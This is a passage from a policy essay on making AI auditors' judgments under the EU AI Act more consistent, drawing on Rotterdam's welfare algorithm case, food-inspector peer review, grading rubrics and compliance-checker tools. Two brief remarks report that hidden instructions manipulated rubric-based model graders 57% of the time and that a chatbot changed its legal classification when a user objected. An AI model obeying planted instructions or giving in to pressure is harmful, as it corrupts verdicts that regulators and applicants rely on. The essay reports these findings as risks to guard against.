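Publishing a formula does not guarantee consistency either. Under New York's definition, no group's ratio can exceed 1, because each group's selection rate is divided by that of the most selected group. Yet Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. An employer can also skip the formula by deciding that the law does not cover its tool.

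## What makes auditors' readings more consistent?

Even New York's formula did not make auditors consistent, so more detailed rules may not be enough. *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness* (Ho and Sherman, 2017) reviews the evidence on how public agencies can get officials to decide similar cases similarly. It cites research in which sentencing rules reduced the differences between judges, but also research in which overly complex rules made officials differ more. Other remedies keep the rule but change how people learn it, check each other's work or explain their decisions.

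### A library of decided cases

Between 2017 and 2021, the city of Rotterdam used an algorithm to choose which welfare recipients to re-examine. One of its variables was low literacy. The city's audit office warned that using literacy could lead to proxy discrimination, in which a harmless-looking variable stands in for a protected characteristic, such as origin, because the two are strongly correlated. Existing law and guidance did not settle which variables a city could use.

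Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit foundation, took up the case on its own initiative. It publishes reasoned advice on individual algorithms, which it calls "algoprudence", a play on jurisprudence. In the European AI Fund's *Interview with Algorithm Audit*, the foundation's staff explain that others can learn from this advice, challenge it and reuse it. They do not certify algorithms as "ok" to use, because nobody has established criteria for that.

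The staff studied the Rotterdam system, asked citizens about their experience of re-examination and wrote a document describing the problem. The main question was which characteristics a city may use to select people. A commission of five discussed it on 30 June 2023. The members were the ombudsman for the Amsterdam region, a researcher from Rotterdam's ombudsman, an alderman from Tilburg and two academics. All five approved the advice in August, and Universiteit Leiden's *Algoprudence* (2023) reports that the Dutch minister for digitalisation received it on 29 November.

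El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, began with the purpose of re-examining welfare benefits. If a city wants to help people correct mistakes, it may reasonably look for those who have trouble with forms. If it treats them as suspects, selection is stressful and the conditions should be stricter. The commission assumed that practice was closer to treating people as suspects, and on that basis accepted 6 variables and rejected 11. The table shows some of them.

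| Variable | Advice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missing an appointment without notice | Accept | It has a reasonable connection with the purpose |
| Age | Accept | Nobody chooses their age, but cities already exempt people above pension age |
| Low literacy | Reject | It is a proxy for origin |
| Postcode | Reject | It is a proxy for origin |
| Assertiveness | Reject | Officials cannot measure it objectively |
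| Work experience in a particular sector | Reject | The job market changes, so one year's data may not fit the next |

The commission also rejected the city's machine-learning method, which combined hundreds or thousands of decision trees. An official could tell a resident only how many of the trees had picked them because of their age. The commission wanted explanations that people could dispute, such as that the resident was in a certain age range and lived in a certain type of household.

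The advice makes later cases easier to decide, even though it never defines "responsible" profiling. Suppose the CV tool ranks applicants partly by postcode. The reason for rejecting postcodes in Rotterdam applies here too, so an auditor who accepts them has to explain what is different. The provider might argue that workers have to live nearby because shifts start at 4 a.m. The auditor could reply that travel time would measure this more directly.

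Age is different because the commission's remark about pension age doesn't apply to warehouse jobs, and EU employment law restricts age discrimination. An auditor who copied the list of accepted variables without the reasons would wrongly accept age.

Decided cases mainly help auditors choose a meaning for an open term. They help less with thresholds. For example, the commission did not specify how strongly a variable must correlate with origin to count as a proxy.

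This method is also slow, taking five months from the meeting to the presentation to the minister for a single system. The commission had unusually detailed information about that system because journalists had obtained the documents under freedom of information law, whereas most audits are confidential. The foundation has no legal mandate, and the advice lists none of the five members as a welfare recipient. No published study appears to have tested whether assessors who read such cases agree more often. The best argument for a library of cases is that courts have long used precedent in this way.

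The advice says that its individual statements do not necessarily match each member's view, but it does not record any disagreements, so a later auditor can't tell which of the 17 verdicts were close.

### Peer review

*Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) describes the best experiment on making inspectors more consistent, a trial with the health department of King County, Washington. The researchers randomly assigned half of the department's food safety inspectors to peer review. For 16 weeks, each of them spent one day a week inspecting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. The two scored violations separately, then discussed their differences. The group also met every week to work through the items that caused the most confusion, and the department used the results to write guidance.

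On the joint visits, inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time. Ho describes two inspectors who watched somebody make Caesar salad dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether to cite a violation. The American model food code has nearly 800 pages, so the disagreement was not due to a lack of rules.

Ho compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of both groups carried out alone. Peer review increased the number of violations that inspectors detected by 17% to 19%. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite anyone, so the gap between strict and lenient inspectors narrowed.

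The random assignment makes this strong evidence that peer review changed how inspectors worked. It is weaker evidence that they became more accurate, because citations can be wrong and the trial had no answer key to check them against. Ho and Elias (2019) add in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* that inspectors still varied substantially afterwards. The county nevertheless extended peer review to all its food inspectors, who now do it every month or two.

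Peer review can help auditors agree more closely on what a term means and how serious a problem has to be to count. Its main drawback is the time it takes. In the trial, inspectors worked in pairs one day in five, with each pair doing one person's inspections, so the department lost roughly 10% of those inspectors' capacity.

AI auditors could copy parts of this programme, but the effect would probably be smaller. The county licenses about 11,000 food businesses, and its inspectors see the same problems again and again, while an AI auditor may assess a few dozen very different systems a year. Auditors could partly make up for this by scoring the same ten old files and comparing their reasons, but the exercise would not reveal disagreements about what evidence to collect.

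King County's inspectors also worked for the same employer, while AI auditors often work for competing firms that have promised their clients confidentiality. A regulator would probably have to organise the sessions and remove identifying details from the files.

The inspectors' disagreements may also have been easier to resolve. Ho and Elias report that the inspectors cited major items differently even when they agreed about the risk to food. Talking to a colleague is a good way for an inspector to learn that they both see the same danger but record it under different headings. It may help Auditor A and Auditor B less, because they disagree about what makes data representative.

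A later experiment on technical judgements was less encouraging. For *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government*, Ho and Ouellette (2020) recruited 336 scientific experts to comment on American patent applications. The results were weaker and the costs higher than expected. The trial is only indirect evidence about peer review among auditors, because outside experts advised officials, whereas in King County colleagues compared their own readings. Ho and Sherman knew of no other randomised trial of peer review in a government agency when they wrote their review.

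Outside pressure can also undo some of the gains in consistency. When King County began displaying ratings at restaurants, inspectors cited fewer critical violations, although independent observers found no appreciable change in the risks. A regulator that publishes AI auditors' verdicts should therefore check whether the auditors become more lenient too.

### Two assessors and a recorded dissent

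Another remedy is to have a second auditor assess the same system independently. Law schools have studied this for decades, because their examiners also judge long texts on questions that can have more than one defensible answer. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, reviews the evidence on grading such texts. In a 1968 study, 17 American law professors graded the same essays. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 reached 0.96.

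The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard tool in test design, shows how quickly reliability rises with the number of graders. If one grader has reliability r, the average of k graders has

reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.58, the formula gives a reliability of 0.73 for two graders, 0.81 for three and 0.96 for 17, which matches the study. The first extra grader adds the most. The formula assumes that graders make independent errors, so it would overstate the reliability of two auditors who trained at the same firm.

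Averaging helps less when the verdict is pass or fail. Suppose a certain share of all competent auditors would pass a file. The table shows how often two randomly chosen auditors would disagree about it, and how often two panels of three would disagree if each decided by majority.

| Share of auditors who would pass the file | Two single auditors differ | Two panels of three differ |
|---|---|---|
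| 90% | 18% | 5% |
| 75% | 38% | 26% |
| 60% | 48% | 46% |

Panels largely eliminate the occasional odd verdict, but when the profession is divided, they are almost as unpredictable as single auditors. A majority verdict then looks more certain than it is. The auditors should also publish the dissent and its reasons, as the European Court of Human Rights does. A provider could then see that its system had only just passed, and a regulator could see which term needed clarifying.

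A record of dissent is also useful because automated tools tend to lose minority views. Nagl describes a study of the Thai bar exam in which three examiners disagreed about how to read an unclear grading rule. Of 26 language models, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading. None reproduced the minority's reading, although it was defensible.

The second auditor must not see the first verdict, since graders are drawn towards a grade they already know. The auditors should also decide in advance how to settle disagreements. With two independent verdicts, a file that 60% of auditors would pass has a 36% chance of passing if one fail is enough to reject it, but an 84% chance if one pass is enough to accept it.

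One assessment under the AI Act costs an estimated €7,500, so adding a second auditor would raise the price to €15,000. If a third auditor had to settle one case in five, the average would be €16,500. A regulator could instead order a second assessment for a random tenth of systems, which would add about 10% to the total cost and show how often auditors disagree. Nobody appears to have tried this with AI audits.

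### Rubrics

Auditors can also divide a broad question into smaller ones with a rubric, which lists the criteria an assessor should check and how much each one counts. A rubric therefore mainly fixes the choice of measure and the rule for combining results.

Mock law exams in Germany show how much a marking scheme can help graders agree. In one exam, 15 or 16 graders marked each script using a model solution but no points scheme. The highest and lowest grades for a script differed by 6.47 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 18. In another exam, the spread was 5.25 points in one group of grades and 2.94 in a group with a marking scheme.

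According to Nagl, graders agree more when their rubric is written for a specific task and they also get examples or training. Experts agree most on yes-or-no criteria. "Is oversight effective?" is therefore a poor criterion for the CV tool. An auditor could instead ask whether the provider set a minimum hit rate before the test, whether recruiters reached it, and whether the planted errors included omissions.

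A good rubric reserves no points for the grader's overall impression, because nobody else can check how the grader awarded them. The author should finalize the rubric before grading starts. If it turns out to have a flaw, the author has to correct it and regrade every script the flaw affected.

Rubrics also have to allow for more than one acceptable solution. Suppose a rubric for human oversight gives four points for having a person approve each rejection and six for being able to recall rejections that the tool has sent by itself. If a recruiter approves every rejection, the second criterion doesn't apply, because the tool sends none by itself. Scoring this design 4 out of 10 would penalize a sensible choice, but scoring it 4 out of 4 would give full marks for much less evidence. The rubric's author should decide in advance how to score such cases, and auditors need to be able to mark a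 criterion as "not applicable" and explain why.

Graders who use the same rubric still differ in strictness and can interpret the same criterion differently. Part of the gain in agreement may come from discarding information. Two auditors who would have scored a system 55 and 90 out of 100 agree completely if the only options are "50 or more" and "less than 50".

Good rubrics take a lot of time because experts have to write them. For one set of Chinese legal tasks, each item took about three hours of expert time, including its rubric. Rubrics written by language models have so far been worse than those written by experts. Companies can also see from a shared rubric what to prepare for, which makes gaming easier.

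### Automated help

Many companies already use software to check whether they comply with the AI Act. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 free tools, most of them online questionnaires. They ran six invented scenarios, including a CV screener, a shop's chatbot and a spam filter, through eight of the questionnaires and analysed the 48 resulting reports.

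These tools help mostly with scope. Ten of the 12 cover the Act's bans and its rules on which systems are high-risk. Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements on data, oversight and accuracy, but only four or five tools cover each of these articles. None of the six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers covers them. The CV company could learn that its tool is high-risk, but would get little help in deciding whether its data are sufficiently representative.

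The reports are also vague. On average, 65% of their sentences contain a hedge such as "may" or "likely", compared with 13% to 23% in collections of scientific text. In the report from the European Commission's own checker, the figure was 83%. Some caution is appropriate because a short questionnaire can't collect all the relevant facts, but Tao and colleagues found that reports often don't distinguish missing facts from real conditions in the law.

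A tool can give confident answers that are wrong. The TÜV Risk Navigator had the lowest share of hedged sentences, at 34%, but it classified a system as prohibited whenever a user selected "real-time biometric identification", although the ban concerns remote identification by law enforcement in public places. A questionnaire with fixed rules will repeat such an error every time a user gives the same answer.

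Chatbots can be inconsistent as well as wrong. Given the same prompt, one chatbot classified a system as prohibited when the chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and, correctly, as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot wrongly classified a system as prohibited, then switched to high-risk after the user objected. The user was right in this case, but a company could also object to get a more lenient answer.

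Tao and colleagues inspected the tools in September 2025. They did not establish the correct legal answer for every report, so their study shows gaps and contradictions better than it measures accuracy.

A tool that reads documents can do more than a questionnaire. In *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026), a language model compares a description of an AI system with the AI Act and four other laws or bills. This takes less than two minutes and costs about $3, although users first needed 28 minutes on average to write the description. The model's scores correlated with experts' consensus at 0.63 for how far a system violated a provision and 0.76 for how relevant the provision was. Between 87% and 94% of its scores were within one point of the experts'.

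These results are good enough to help a small company find likely problems, but not to replace an auditor. A correlation measures how similarly the tool and the experts rank systems, so it would still be perfect if every score were one point too lenient, which could turn many fails into passes. Scoring within one point of the experts is also easy on a short scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, a tool that always answered 3 would do so whenever the experts gave a 2, 3 or 4. The tool also depends on what the company writes about itself.

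Consistency and correctness therefore need separate tests. An auditor can measure consistency by running the tool repeatedly on the same file, with different versions of the rubric and different models, to see which variations change the verdict. Measuring correctness requires verdicts from people who judged the same files without seeing the tool's answer. If several verdicts are defensible, all of them should count as correct. Nagl cites research in which model judges chosen to match a single forced answer performed up to 31% worse.

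A Polish study shows why the first test is not enough. A language model graded three judgments written for a public procurement exam, using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, but the exam committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. Running the model again might well have produced the same high scores.

Several techniques can make a model's readings more consistent. An auditor can keep using the same version of the model, since updates have shifted the severity of model graders by as much as 133 points out of 1,000. The model can quote the passage behind each finding, and a simple program can check that the passage exists, though not whether it supports the finding. Before using the model, the auditor should also test it on altered files. Padding a file with empty text should not raise its score,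 and deleting a crucial safeguard should lower it. Hidden instructions are a serious risk, because in one set of tests they manipulated rubric-based model graders 57% of the time.

The tool can also pass uncertain cases to a person, but this saves less work. In one calculus exam, people had to grade about 70% of the items for the results to be as accurate as human grading.

### Should every auditor read a term the same way?

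All of these remedies push auditors towards a common reading, which is not always desirable. The strongest reason to want one is equal treatment. Ho reports that American judges who decide disability claims approve between 4% and 98% of them, depending on the judge. Immigration judges in New York grant asylum in 6% to 91% of cases, even though the court assigns cases without regard to their merits. People whose cases depend so heavily on the choice of judge can complain of unequal treatment, and so can a job applicant rejected by a CV tool that a different auditor would have kept off the market.

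A common reading also helps companies, because they can plan for a known requirement, and it prevents them from shopping for a lenient auditor. If three auditors each independently had a 40% chance of passing the CV company's data, the company would have a 78% chance of getting a pass by trying all three and keeping the best result.

Context is a reason not to treat different uses alike, but it doesn't justify different verdicts on two tools that do the same job for similar people. As the Rotterdam case illustrates, using low literacy to find suspects is very different from using it to find people who need help with a form. A single rule on low literacy would either allow the first use or forbid the second.

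The more serious objection is that auditors may agree early on a bad reading. In the first platform audits, EY accepted Meta's view that the age a user states is enough to determine who is a minor. If all auditors had adopted that reading, the Commission would have had to overturn the whole profession's practice when it later issued guidelines on protecting minors.

Suppose a new term has two plausible readings, and auditors have a 30% chance of choosing the wrong one. If they all adopt the same reading, there is a 30% chance that every verdict that depends on it is wrong. If each auditor chooses separately with the same odds, about 30% of those verdicts will be wrong. The expected number of errors is the same, but when auditors choose separately, their disagreement shows that the term needs clarifying. A shared mistake is easier to correct once somebody notices it, but noticing it may take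 much longer.

Disagreement among auditors is therefore most useful when a requirement is new and the auditors publish their reasons. When the requirement is older or the reasons stay secret, disagreement has few benefits to offset the unfairness.

### Fixed procedure, open threshold

One compromise is to require every auditor to follow the same procedure and give reasons, but let the threshold depend on the context. Nagl's account of German exam law shows how this can work. Examiners may set their own standard for an exam but must apply it to every candidate's paper. They may not mark a defensible, well-argued answer wrong just because it differs from the model solution. Candidates are entitled to the essential reasons for their grade, and if they raise a substantiated objection, the examiners must reconsider.

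Courts divide the work similarly in disputes over exam marks. They fully review whether an examiner marked a defensible answer as wrong. On matters like how persuasive an answer is, they check only for particular faults, such as the examiner reading the answer incompletely, applying unequal standards, contradicting themselves or considering irrelevant factors.

Under such a regime, an AI auditor would have to write down the threshold before seeing the results, justify it by the possible harm, and apply it to every client with a comparable system. Auditor A would have to explain why a 20% shortfall is tolerable in data about warehouse applicants, and Auditor B why the error rate must be known to within 5 points rather than 6. They might still disagree, but a regulator could compare their reasons, and either auditor might find their own figure hard to defend.

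Unlike students, who normally can't choose their examiner, companies usually can choose their auditor. An auditor who applies a lenient threshold equally to all clients would obey the rules and attract more clients. The compromise therefore works much better if someone other than the company assigns the auditor, as in the Gujarat trial, or if a regulator sets a minimum threshold for all auditors.

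It also matters who decides what the context requires. Two hiring tools for the same kind of job might have limits of 2% and 5% for wrongful rejections only because different companies set them. The provider with the 5% limit, or its auditor, should have to justify the higher limit by pointing to a difference in how its tool is used, such as a recruiter who reads every rejected application.

Giving reasons takes little work compared with a second audit, but auditors may start to copy standard paragraphs from one report to the next. A regulator could discourage this by reading a random sample of reports and asking the auditors to defend them. If auditors of hiring tools settled on similar figures in many well-argued reports, the Commission could eventually turn those figures into common specifications, with much better evidence than it had at the start.
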